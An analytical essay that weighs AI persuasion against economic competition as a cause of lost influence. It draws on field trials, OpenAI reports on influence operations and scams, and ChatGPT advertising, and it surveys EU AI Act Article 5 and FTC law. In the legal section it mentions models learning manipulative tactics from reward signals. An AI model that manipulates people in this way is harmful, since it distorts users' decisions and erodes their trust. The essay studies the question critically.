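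One user was Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia. Parsi calls himself "personally pretty against AI" and has proposed blocking new data centres that local people don't support, but he adopted the tool as another way to make voters feel heard. This is roughly what the strategy-stealing assumption predicts, since a campaign with little chance of winning could use the same method as a strong one. However, this only restores equality between campaigns, and the voters who receive the texts don't gain anything comparable.

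According to Tadepalli, 1.7% of the voters targeted by one campaign's chatbot replied, and 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. Out of 100,000 voters, that would be 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations. An hour of texting may contain only a handful of messages, but some of these people probably read more arguments than participants in the experiments did. People who stay engaged that long are unlikely to be typical voters.

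### Covert influence operations

OpenAI bans accounts that use ChatGPT for covert influence operations, which try to manipulate public opinion while hiding who is behind them. It also publishes reports on these operations. The first, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), covered five operations and found that OpenAI's services had not significantly increased their audiences. It rated them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six according to how far an operation spreads, and none scored above two. Tadepalli notes that many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

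Two Chinese operations did no better in 2026. One posted comments and images blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills, and the other criticised US tariffs and technology policy. Most posts received little or no visible engagement. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) rates the activity at one, meaning it stayed on a single platform and showed no sign of spreading further.

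A Russian operation got further. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake research institute with a "sovereignty index" favorable to Russia. Of 36 articles that OpenAI sampled from the institute's website, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. Few people saw the social media posts that ChatGPT wrote to promote the institute, but the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of category three, which covers operations on several platforms with some signs of reaching real audiences.

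AI may have contributed little to that larger audience. One operator used ChatGPT to make logos for a dozen Telegram channels, and another used it to write German posts for one of them, but someone still had to attract the followers. In a 2024 interview carried by LAist, Ben Nimmo of OpenAI told journalists that AI helps with volume and translation but doesn't solve the main problem, which is distribution. The Chinese operators seem to have agreed, since a work report that one group uploaded to ChatGPT dealt with how to build believable Facebook personas, find an audience through groups and advertisements, and avoid detection.

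These reports are reasonable evidence that producing cheap text with AI isn't enough to attract readers, but weaker evidence that covert AI persuasion fails in general, because OpenAI only sees operators who use its models. OpenAI notes in its June report that China's strategy emphasises open-weight models, which operators can run on their own computers without showing their prompts to anyone. An operation that succeeded without attracting attention might never appear in a report. OpenAI also has a stake in the subject, because it sells the tool and because the Chinese operations attacked it and the data centres it relies on.

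Engagement also measures only reach. The posts about electricity prices linked to real news stories and repeated a worry that many Americans already had. Even if millions had read them, it would be hard to tell whose opinions they had changed.

### Fraud

Fraud is the simplest case of persuasion transferring influence, because the victim hands over money. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), which followed a tip from WhatsApp, describes a group in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to run investment, romance and gambling scams and to impersonate the police. An earlier case study, *Scam operations* (2025), covers networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria and used AI for scripts, impersonation, translation and conversations with victims.

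It is hard to say how much these groups gained from AI. Victims usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote to them, so complaint counts would be an unreliable measure of AI's role. Some victims would also have lost their money to the same gang without AI. Translation may be the clearest gain, since it lets a gang approach people whose language none of its members speak.

Fraud also needs to persuade a much smaller share of people than politics does. Suppose a gang texts 100,000 people and gets the same 1.7% response rate as the political campaign. If one in a hundred of those who reply loses $10,000, the gang takes $170,000 from 17 victims. Seventeen extra votes would almost never change the result of a congressional election. Low response rates are therefore less reassuring when a single success is worth a lot, as with a pension or a will.

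### Advertisements in ChatGPT

ChatGPT has shown advertisements since early 2026. They can appear on the free plan and on Go, a cheap paid plan, but not on Plus, Pro, or the business and education plans. Someone who asks for help choosing a mattress may see a mattress advertisement next to the answer.

By default, ChatGPT's advertising system selects advertisements using the topic of the current conversation and the user's general location and device type. If users opt in to personalised advertising, it can also use their activity in ChatGPT, including context from conversations and advertisements they have interacted with. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* that advertisers see totals such as views and clicks but have no access to chats or memories. OpenAI labels the advertisements, keeps them visually separate, and says,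 "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you."

That separation between advertisements and answers matters more than the quality of the targeting. In the eBook experiment, instructing the chatbot to persuade changed far more choices than putting sponsored books first did. If OpenAI keeps its promise, its advertisements are closer to ordinary search advertising than to a salesperson's pitch. They take some of a free user's attention, but the chatbot gives the same advice on mattresses as it would if no mattress company had paid.

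The same experiment shows why the promise may be hard to keep. Advertisers would probably pay far more for a recommendation in the answer than for a box beside it. *OpenAI is testing more ads in ChatGPT* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that OpenAI has been expanding its advertising and by October was testing further formats, including display advertisements. Display advertisements can stay separate from answers, so this expansion doesn't break the promise, but it does make the company more dependent on advertisers.

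Outside researchers have started to study who sees advertisements on ChatGPT's free and low-cost plans (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, 2026). Checking whether advertising affects the answers would be harder. A tester could ask the same question on a free and a paid plan and compare the recommendations, but this would miss any bias shared by both plans.

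People who can't afford a better plan would be hurt most if the separation between advertisements and answers weakened. Someone who distrusts sponsored advice can pay for Plus to avoid it, but Go subscribers may see advertisements even though they pay a fee. Poorer users are also less able to pay for a second opinion. Under the strategy-stealing assumption, this matters because free users currently depend on OpenAI's policy to keep their assistant from partly serving someone else's interests. They have no say over that policy, and it could change without any action on their part.

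There could also be less direct effects that the promise doesn't cover. A company that earns money when conversations turn to shopping gains when its assistant brings up products more often, even if no advertiser influences which products it recommends. A user might get honest advice about mattresses and still end up buying more things. OpenAI's statement doesn't suggest that its assistant brings up products more often for this reason, but a test for favoured brands wouldn't detect it if it did.

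### The case that real-world AI persuasion is missing

Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive in practice as in experiments, its effects should be visible by now. Campaigns and intelligence agencies have access to it. Yet Republicans paid for most of the AI-generated advertisements and lost heavily, few voters answered the chatbots, and the influence operations attracted almost nobody. Polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. If the AI advertising had worked, it should have produced a late swing towards Republicans that the polls partly missed.

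The polling evidence is weaker than it looks. Campaigns spent the $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, and would presumably have spent most of it on conventional ones otherwise, so the effect of AI depends on how much more persuasive its advertisements were. If they were 20% more persuasive, the $187 million would have had the same effect as about $224 million spent on conventional advertisements. The extra $37 million is roughly half a per cent of all ad spending in the cycle. Nobody could detect a difference that small in an election result, let alone in a four-point polling error.

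Timing is another problem, because the Wesleyan Media Project was already finding AI-generated advertisements in May, so polls would have picked up much of any effect as it happened. The parties also differed in many other ways, including ad spending. In late October, 93% of ad spending in Georgia's Senate race and 84% in North Carolina's was pro-Democratic. AI could have helped Republicans slightly in such states without coming close to offsetting the spending gap.

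Most of the money also went on 30-second videos, which have room for very few claims and so give up AI's advantage in volume. Simon notes that in the large UK experiments, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than static messages. The midterms are therefore decent evidence that fake videos don't transform elections, but they hardly tested persuasion by conversation.

Campaigns also had little time to adopt it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), which reports the experiments in which AI beat champion debaters, first appeared less than five months before the election. Some of the investment may prove useful later. Javaid's *Postmortem of AI ads* (2026) reports that the data AI companies gathered this time will help them aim future advertisements at very specific audiences. The experiments give some reason to doubt this, since personal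 information added little to AI's persuasiveness, but choosing whom to contact may be more valuable than tailoring the message.

Tadepalli's explanation for the missing effects is that real persuaders have to compete for people's attention. This is more convincing than the polling argument, and it fits well with the low response to campaign texts and the weak effect of the stealth chatbot in Kalla's eight-week trial. Tadepalli also suggests that people who volunteer for experiments don't hold their beliefs very strongly. This is less convincing, because Costello and colleagues found that AI reduced strong and weak conspiracy beliefs by similar amounts.

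Simon makes a related case and thinks these limits apply to good uses as well as bad ones. An AI that could talk people out of smoking would still have to get smokers to talk to it. By the cost estimates Simon cites, a campaign with AI could win over about 1.3 to 2.1 times as many voters for the same money, so an opponent without AI would need up to about twice the budget to keep up. That is a serious disadvantage in a close race, but it is nothing like losing control of what voters think.

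Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also concludes that AI's advantage probably doesn't carry over outside the lab yet, but stresses that this is hard to know. Linch thinks people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity. Persuasion, broadly defined, includes building relationships, holding attention and creating new ideologies, and a short debate with a stranger tests little of that.

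Tadepalli limits the argument to political and social media persuasion, and sets aside cases such as an AI that controls what a platform recommends. This exception is important because the company behind a popular assistant already has its users' attention, while a campaign has to find voters and get them to listen. Users may rarely discuss politics with the assistant, but they themselves ask it what to buy, which treatment to try or where to put their savings. The shortage of attention that protects people from campaign texts therefore gives them little protection from the assistant's answers.

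## How large persuasion is beside economic competition

People without AI can lose influence because others get richer faster, or because someone persuades them to use what they have differently. Nobody has measured both losses on one scale, but published figures and some arithmetic give a rough idea of their sizes. A modest gap in growth rates probably affects people's share of wealth more than AI persuasion does today. Persuasion is more likely to be the larger cause of loss when it changes laws, because a single law can move more wealth than many individual conversations.

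### What the economy spends on persuasion

WARC's *Global advertising spend surges 11.9% to $1.34trn this year despite consumer caution* (2026) forecasts that advertisers will spend about $1.34 trillion worldwide in 2026, and $1,395 per person in the US. That is about 1.1% of world output and 1.5% of US output, if world output is roughly $120 trillion and US output is roughly $94,000 per person. Advertising grew at about the same rate as GDP for decades, until the pandemic, according to Axios' *Ad market reaches its highest share of GDP* (2026). Axios and WPP Media's *This Year Next Year 2026 Midyear Forecast* (2026) both report that advertising's share of GDP is now larger than at the height of the dot-com boom.

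Politics is a tiny part of this. *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that US political advertisers spent just over $12 billion in the two-year cycle, or about 0.02% of GDP a year. (The Wesleyan Media Project counted about $7 billion, but its count stopped in late October and probably covered fewer races.) House and Senate candidates had spent around $3.2 billion by late October, according to *How much are candidates spending for the 2026 midterm?* (USAFacts, 2026), but much of that presumably paid for advertisements already included in the $12 billion. Lobbying cost about $5.3 billion in 2025, by Bloomberg Government's count, which is also about 0.02% of GDP. Total US advertising spending is therefore roughly 40 times spending on political advertising and lobbying combined.

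In *One Quarter of GDP Is Persuasion* (1995), Deirdre McCloskey and Arjo Klamer got a far higher number by counting work instead of spending. They guessed how much of each occupation's working time goes to persuasion: all of it for lawyers, three-quarters for managers, salespeople and teachers, half for police officers, and a quarter for natural scientists. With these weights, persuasion made up the equivalent of 31 million of the 119 million US jobs in 1993, or 26%. Antioch, in *Revisiting McCloskey and Klamer after a quarter of a century*, applied similar weights to later data and got 30% for 2009.

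Labour receives about 60% of US income, so if 30% of work is persuasion, that work accounts for about 18% of GDP. Antioch guessed that a fifth to a quarter of capital income also comes from persuasion, which adds 8 to 10 percentage points. He thought the true total might be nearer 30% because official statistics undercount assets such as brand names.

The result depends heavily on the weights. Managers and salespeople account for 20 million of the 31 million jobs. If they spent a quarter of their time persuading instead of three-quarters, the 1993 figure would fall from 26% to 15%. The definition is also broad. It includes a teacher encouraging a class to work through fractions and a nurse persuading a patient to take a pill, neither of whom gains long-run influence at anyone's expense.

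McCloskey later argued that "sweet talk" can't be mere cheap talk if it accounts for a quarter of national income. That is a fair reply to economists who ignore persuasion, but spending and working hours measure effort, and opposing efforts can cancel out. If both sides in a lawsuit hire twice as many lawyers, persuasion's share of GDP rises, but the verdict may not change. Antioch argues, citing Stergios Skaperdas and Samarth Vaidya's work on persuasion as a contest, that lobbying campaigns with different budgets can have similar chances of success. In the 2026 midterms, Republicans spent $5.51 billion on advertising and Democrats spent $5.11 billion, but the Republicans lost badly. Commercial advertising also changes established brands' sales very little relative to its cost.

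AI could make spending an even worse measure of persuasion's effect. If a chatbot replaces a team of canvassers and persuades more people for less money, persuasion's share of GDP falls while its effect grows.

### How far conversations could move people in a year

A better measure combines how many people a persuader reaches with how much of the effect lasts:

$$\text{yearly shift} = \text{share of people reached} \times \text{effect still present later}$$

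In the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, 1.9 points of AI's effect on opinions remained after five to ten months. If a persuader reaches 1.7% of people, the share who replied to one campaign's chatbot, the average opinion across the population shifts by 0.03 points. Reaching 10% shifts it by 0.19 points, and reaching everyone shifts it by 1.9. The confidence interval for the lasting effect ran from 0.4 to 3.3 points, so the shift from reaching 10% could be between 0.04 and 0.33 points.

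Reach makes far more difference here than skill. AI was about one and a half times as persuasive as champion debaters, but reaching everyone instead of 1.7% of people multiplies the shift by 59. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people's exposure to digital content varies much more than the persuasiveness of each exposure.

A few companies already control much of the reach that advertisers buy. WARC expects Alphabet, Amazon and Meta to take 59.7% of advertising spending outside China in 2026. Some of that reach is moving to AI. WPP Media forecasts that advertising in generative search will grow from $5.1 billion in 2026 to more than $100 billion by 2030.

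The calculation leaves out human persuaders for the other side. If they reached the same people, the lasting shift would be about 1.5 points instead of 1.9, since only 0.4 points of the human persuaders' effect lasted. The net effect also depends on what the conversation replaced. Someone who talks to a persuasive AI instead of reading a partisan newsletter may end up less one-sided than before.

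Repeated conversations could make the shift larger. If each one only restored the effect that had faded since the last, frequent contact could keep the shift near its immediate size of 12.9 points, almost seven times the lasting shift, but only while the contact continued. If the effects accumulated, the shift would grow every year.

### The same loss from slower growth

Suppose two groups each start with half of all wealth. The group with AI earns 5% a year and the group without it earns 2%. After 20 years, the slower group's share is

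$$\frac{1.02^{20}}{1.02^{20}+1.05^{20}} \approx 36\%$$

Now suppose that both groups grow at the same rate, but that each year persuasion redirects a fraction $p$ of what the group without AI still controls. That group ends up with the same 36% if $0.5\,(1-p)^{20} = 0.36$, which makes $p$ about 1.6%. This is a net figure, after subtracting anything the group wins back by persuading others.

The table varies these assumptions. Its numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. The last column shows how many people a persuader would have to reach each year to do as much damage as the growth gap, if a lasting shift of 1.9 points redirected 1.9% of the wealth of the people reached.

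| Growth with and without AI (% a year) | Years | Final share of the group without AI (%) | Redirection with the same result (% a year) | Reach needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 4 | 20 | 45 | 0.5 | 26% |
| 5 and 2 | 20 | 36 | 1.6 | 86% |
| 5 and 2 | 50 | 19 | 1.9 | Everyone |
| 10 and 2 | 20 | 18 | 5.0 | Impossible |

Persuasion does much less damage when its reach is more realistic. A persuader who reached 1.7% of the group each year would leave it with 49.7% of all wealth after 20 years, and one who reached 10% a year would leave it with 48.1%. Reaching 10% does about as much damage as a growth gap of 0.4 percentage points.

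Even these figures probably overstate the effect of persuasion. People are much less willing to give up property than to change their rating of a policy, and AI's effect on donations was undetectable four and a half months later. The calculation also assumes that each year's shift adds to the last. If it doesn't, the group loses 1.9% of its holding even when the persuader reaches everyone, and a three-point growth gap causes a larger loss by the second year. If constant contact kept the full 12.9 points in place and every point redirected 1% of the group's wealth, the loss from the growth gap would still overtake the loss from persuasion after nine years.

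Permanent decisions, such as gifts and wills, are an important exception, because the effect only has to last until the person acts. Suppose that 3% of a group's wealth passes through wills and large gifts each year, and that a trusted assistant is present for every decision and redirects 12.9% of the money. The group then loses about 0.4% of its wealth a year, as much as it would lose from a growth gap of 0.8 percentage points. However, the 12.9% figure comes from conversations about policy, and people are probably much harder to persuade about their wills.

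The two losses also differ in kind. A group whose wealth grows by 2% a year is 49% richer after 20 years, even though its share of total wealth has fallen. The household in the wetlands example could still restore them, perhaps more than it had planned, unless richer buyers had pushed up the price of land. If an AI has persuaded the household to support another cause, the household restores none. Relative wealth matters most when people must outbid each other to achieve their goals, and much less when those goals have a fixed cost.

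### Close elections and votes on who gets what

Even a very small average shift can decide an election. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million. If 269 of his voters there had chosen Al Gore, Gore would have become president.

Few elections are that close. Suppose that across many contested races, one candidate's margin is equally likely to be anything from a 10-point loss to a 10-point win. Moving 0.19% of voters from one candidate to the other changes the margin by 0.38 points, which flips about two races in a hundred. A persuader that can't tell in advance which two will be close has to pay to reach voters in all of them. But two seats could change who controls an evenly divided legislature. Votes for well-known candidates may also be harder to change than the policy opinions on which the 0.19% figure is based.

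Votes also matter because everyone has one. In the growth example, the slower group's share of wealth falls from 50% to 36%, but its share of votes doesn't change. Those votes may be its best protection as the wealth gap grows, so the richer group has a strong reason to try to influence them.

Suppose a referendum proposes a yearly tax of 1% on the faster group's wealth, with the money going to the slower group. If the tax doesn't affect growth, the slower group will have 46% of all wealth after 20 years instead of 36%. Suppose also that 52% of voters support the tax. A persuader can defeat it by turning a little more than 2% of voters against it, which would leave the slower group with ten percentage points less of all wealth. If the persuader instead talked the slower group out of 2% of its property, the group would lose only one point.

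This example favours the persuader because it ignores the campaign for the tax and the chance of a later referendum. A two-point shift across a whole electorate is also hard to achieve. In field experiments on ballot measures, contact moved voters by about three points on average, so a campaign with the same effect would have to reach roughly two-thirds of the electorate. An AI that moved people by ten points would have to reach about a fifth.

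### What lobbying earns

Lobbyists have to persuade far fewer people than campaigns do, and those people can change the law directly. Tax is an obvious subject for lobbyists, and lobbying filings about it rose by 20% in 2025. AI companies are part of the growth in lobbying, with OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying up nearly 70%, to almost $3 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*. KLCC's *This year's midterms are the most expensive in U.S. history* (2026) reports that the AI industry was also one of the main sources of money for the midterms.

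The best-known estimate of what lobbying earns comes from a tax holiday that Congress passed in 2004, which let US companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. In *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (2009), Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz calculated that companies that lobbied for the tax holiday saved more than $220 in tax for every dollar they spent lobbying.

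That number is a poor guide to what lobbying usually earns. It comes from a measure that passed, and companies also pay for a lot of lobbying that fails. The calculation also attributes the entire saving to lobbying, though Congress might have passed something similar anyway. More than 800 companies used the tax holiday, including many that hadn't lobbied for it. And if another dollar of lobbying reliably earned $220, it would be hard to explain why American companies spend only a few billion dollars a year on it.

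Lobbying can still be worth the money even if it rarely changes the outcome. If it raised the chance of the tax holiday passing by one percentage point, each dollar would have earned $2.20 on average. In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016), Karam Kang found that lobbying had a very small effect on whether energy policies became law, but the average return was over 130% because the policies were worth so much to the companies.

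In *Lobbying and Taxes* (2009), Brian Richter, Krislert Samphantharak and Jeffrey Timmons found that firms that spent more on lobbying in one year paid lower effective tax rates in the next. Comparing many firms avoids the problem of choosing one famous success, but it doesn't fully establish cause and effect, since a firm may lobby more when it is already well placed to get a tax break.

None of these studies isolates the effect of persuasion. Lobbyists also offer access, draft legislation and work for clients who donate to campaigns, and a better argument may add little to these. The studies are decent evidence that changing a rule can be worth far more than it costs to try, but much weaker evidence that AI would make lobbying more successful, because a politician's trust and time are harder to get than a well-written briefing.

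### When persuasion would be the larger channel

Persuasion is most likely to outweigh economic competition when people without AI earn nearly the same returns as everyone else, as they might if they own shares in companies that use it. If the gap in returns were only 0.2 percentage points, a persuader who reached 10% of them each year would do more damage than the gap, as long as the effects lasted and added up. People with no savings have little property for anyone to redirect, so their votes are the more valuable target.

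The persuader would also need wide reach and little opposition, conditions that fit the owner of a trusted assistant better than a political campaign. Equal access to AI wouldn't necessarily solve this. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even when both sides use the best models, the companies that build them can still influence the result by deciding which positions the models will argue for. They also describe a more hopeful case, in which persuasive AI becomes cheap enough for small charities and grassroots campaigners to compete with much richer opponents.

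Very fast growth would reduce the gains from persuading people to give up their property, but would make persuading them about tax matter more. If the group with AI grew by 10% a year and the group without it by 2%, the slower group would have 18% of all wealth after 20 years. The 1% tax would raise that to 28%, making its share more than 50% larger. With growth of 5% and 2%, the same tax would make its share only about 25% larger.

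## What the law prohibits

Christiano pointed out that a large coalition can forbid a strategy instead of copying it. For AI persuasion, the closest such ban is Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits AI that manipulates people in seriously harmful ways. The harm requirement narrows the ban considerably. Consumer law covers much of the commercial manipulation that Article 5 misses, but few laws deal with open persuasion by a much better equipped side, or with gradual changes in what people want.

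### Harmful manipulation: Article 5(1)(a)

Article 5(1)(a) applies to companies that supply an AI system and to organisations that use one, so a campaign can break it by using a chatbot that another company supplies. An authority has to show that the system used a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique, and that the technique had the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must involve an appreciable loss of their ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. It must also have caused, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to someone else.

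The Act leaves most of these terms undefined. The main guide to them is *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the terms mean.

Subliminal techniques work through things people can't consciously perceive, such as images that flash past too quickly or words masked by other sounds. The Commission also includes "misdirection", in which a system draws attention to some content so that people miss other content. That might cover a chatbot that talks at length about one product to keep attention off rival products, but the Commission gives no such example.

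Purposefully manipulative techniques undermine a person's free choice, usually by exploiting biases or psychological weaknesses. A technique can count as purposefully manipulative even if no human intended the manipulation. The ban can apply to a model that learned manipulative tactics from its training data, or from being rewarded for answers that people rated highly. It doesn't apply to incidental manipulation if the supplier took suitable precautions.

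Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. The Commission's example is a chatbot that imitates the voice of a friend or relative to run a scam. Ordinary factual errors may not count as deceptive if the supplier has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive settings such as health and elections. A political campaign would therefore have trouble relying on this exception, even if its chatbot made false claims only because the campaign had told it to use lots of facts.

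The ban covers techniques that people notice but can't control or resist, according to *Recital 29* in the Act's explanatory preamble. In this respect, the law is broader than definitions that require manipulation to be covert.

An effect on behaviour counts as a material distortion only if it is substantial, but it doesn't have to be intended. The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot that encourages some users to exercise without rest or water, which could give one of them a heart attack. The chatbot's maker could break the law this way even if it was trying to make people healthier.

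By default, authorities consider how a technique would affect an average member of the group it targets, as they do in consumer law. That test works poorly for a message written for one person, so the Commission lets authorities consider a specific individual instead. It also notes that under consumer law even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision, so selective truth-telling is not automatically safe.

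Proving that people would have decided differently could be hard. In the eBook experiment, a little over half of the people who chose a sponsored book with the persuasive chatbot would presumably have picked something else with the neutral one, but nobody could tell which ones. The Act partly allows for this, because it covers groups as well as individuals and a likely effect is enough. But outside an experiment, there is often no neutral version of the chatbot to compare with.

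### The harm requirement

Many cases that meet the prohibition's other conditions would not meet the one on harm. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and tells authorities to consider how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. A chatbot that encourages self-harm clearly meets the condition, as does one that sells fraudulent products and causes large losses. A companion app that uses human-like emotion to keep people engaged does not, unless it is likely to cause something like an unhealthy dependency. The Commission would allow a therapeutic chatbot to use subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking, because the benefits to their health outweigh the discomfort.

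The list of harms doesn't include losing influence over the future. The Commission mentions wider harms to society, but mainly as something that can accompany harm to individuals. It also wants the effect on each individual to be material and significant, however many people a system reaches. Suppose an assistant steers each of its 100 million users into spending €5 a year on things they wouldn't otherwise have bought. The sellers take in €500 million a year, but probably none of the users has suffered significant harm. The strategy-stealing assumption is about shares of influence, so the total matters much more than whether anyone noticed the €5.

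### Exploiting vulnerable people: Article 5(1)(b)

Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI that exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It has the same requirements of material distortion and significant harm, but an authority doesn't have to identify a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique, or show that people lost the ability to make an informed decision.

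The Commission's examples for age include a toy that rewards children for increasingly risky challenges and a system that targets older people with unnecessary insurance or deceptive investments. For disability, it describes a mental health chatbot that exploits users' limited intellectual capacity to sell them expensive medical products.

Social and economic situations include extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority. Temporary situations such as unemployment, heavy debt or migration status may also count. An advertiser would probably break the law by using AI to find desperate people in poor postcodes and sell them predatory loans, but probably not by targeting people based on their model of phone, even though phone model is somewhat related to income.

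Loneliness isn't a protected vulnerability, because anyone can be lonely. An AI companion that exploits it could still break Article 5(1)(a), but an authority would have to prove that provision's additional elements. Having no capable AI isn't a protected vulnerability either. Many people without it are poor or elderly and so get some protection, but a healthy, middle-income person who faces a far more capable persuader gets none from the vulnerability provision.

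### Lawful persuasion and advertising

The Commission describes lawful persuasion as open about its aims, accurate, and respectful of people's ability to weigh what they hear. It may appeal to emotions as well as reason. Consent can also matter. For example, a language course may use subliminal techniques if it tells its users and they freely agree.

The EU AI Act restricts advertising fairly lightly. *Recital 29* says that common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law are not manipulative in themselves. The Commission accepts personalised advertisements on the same basis, but one of its examples of manipulation is secretly reading customers' emotions to offer them higher prices at a weak moment. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025), a law firm's guide, concludes that the bans are unlikely to catch most standard commercial advertising.

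Much manipulation therefore isn't lawful persuasion in the Commission's sense but does too little harm for Article 5 to prohibit it. The Commission also wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly, since they carry the Act's highest fines.

### The older bans on subliminal advertising

The word "subliminal" comes from a much older worry. In 1957, the market researcher James Vicary announced that flashing "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" during films at a New Jersey cinema had raised popcorn sales by 58% and Coca-Cola sales by 18%. The news caused a public outcry, and Britain and Australia banned the practice. In 1962, Vicary admitted that he had collected too little data to mean anything, but the bans remained. The US Federal Communications Commission declared subliminal techniques contrary to the public interest in 1974, and European law has prohibited them in television advertising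 since 1989. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes that the AI Act guidelines build on this tradition and include images flashed during video among their examples.

Later evidence suggests that subliminal messages do very little. Charles Trappey's 1996 meta-analysis found a negligible effect on what consumers chose. In 1991, Anthony Greenwald and colleagues tested self-help tapes that supposedly contained hidden messages to improve memory or self-esteem, and swapped the labels on some of them. The tapes didn't have the effects their makers claimed, but many listeners believed they had improved in whichever one the label named. In the best-known positive result, from 2006, Johan Karremans and colleagues found that flashing the name of a brand of iced tea made people more likely to choose it, but only if they were already thirsty.

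The old ban is easy to apply because it prohibits a recognisable technique, whether or not anyone is harmed. Advertisers give up almost nothing by complying, since the technique hardly works. By contrast, the most effective known methods of conversational AI use visible text, much of it true, and are hard to distinguish from ordinary explanation. The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act covered only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament pushed to add manipulative and deceptive ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Without that addition, the Act's ban would have missed nearly every form of AI persuasion that researchers have shown to work.

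### Dates, fines and enforcement

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The bans in Article 5 take effect |
| 2 August 2025 | The rules on fines take effect, and member states are due to name their authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement powers and the disclosure rules in Article 50 take effect |
| 2 December 2026 | New Article 5 bans on sexual imagery take effect |

A company that breaks Article 5 of the AI Act can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

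Enforcement has barely begun. The Future of Privacy Forum treats the bans as enforceable from August 2025 but found that no authority had announced action by early 2026. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) dates the enforcement rules to August 2026 and notes that in May member states were still choosing their authorities. Most of the states the Commission consulted saw no need to change the list of bans, largely because nobody had experience applying it. No case about manipulation seems to have become public by early December 2026, though four months is a short time for a first investigation.

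The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended Article 5 in July 2026. It banned AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent, and left the two manipulation bans unchanged. It also gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for enforcing those bans on most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, which would include the big companies' own chatbots. National authorities remain responsible when a campaign or shop builds a chatbot on another company's model.

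The AI Office can demand information and inspect a company's premises, data and records. These powers could uncover a chatbot's hidden instructions, which may be the best evidence of what it was meant to do. It is less clear whether the office has enough staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 staff when the office's powers over those models began. Those staff also have to consider risks other than manipulation.

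### Other European rules

Article 50 requires suppliers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. It doesn't require them to disclose who is paying for the chatbot or what it is meant to achieve. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) found that such a label made almost no difference to how persuasive a chatbot was. Article 50 also requires labels on deepfakes and on some AI-written text about matters of public interest. AI output must also carry hidden machine-readable marks, which suppliers had until 2 December 2026 to add to systems already on the market.

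Regulation 2024/900 requires political advertisers to identify their advertisements and name the sponsor. They may use personal data to target people online only if they collected the data from those people and obtained their explicit consent. They may not profile people using sensitive data such as religion or health. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say that the regulation doesn't govern AI chatbots. This may be too strong, because the regulation's definition of political advertising covers messages spread by any means, which could include a campaign's chatbot. An independent assistant that happens to favour one party fits the definition much less well.

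The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits businesses from misleading consumers or pressuring them aggressively. AIPPI's *Harmful Manipulation, Deception and Exploitation* points out that the directive's test is nearly the same as Article 5's, since the practice must be likely to make a consumer decide to buy something they otherwise would not have. The main difference is that the directive does not require significant harm. Hiding the commercial purpose of a message can be enough to violate it. But the directive protects people only as consumers, so it offers little protection against manipulation of their votes or beliefs.

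Article 25 of the Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing dark patterns, which are interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. For example, a social network may not deliberately make it confusing to refuse an offer. The prohibition does not apply to practices already covered by consumer or data protection law, and a chatbot that only talks privately to its users may not count as an online platform.

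### The United States and China

The nearest US equivalent is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Under the commission's 1980 policy statement, a small harm to many people can be substantial. The assistant that costs each of its users €5 would therefore be easier to challenge under this standard than under Article 5, at least if users couldn't reasonably avoid the loss.

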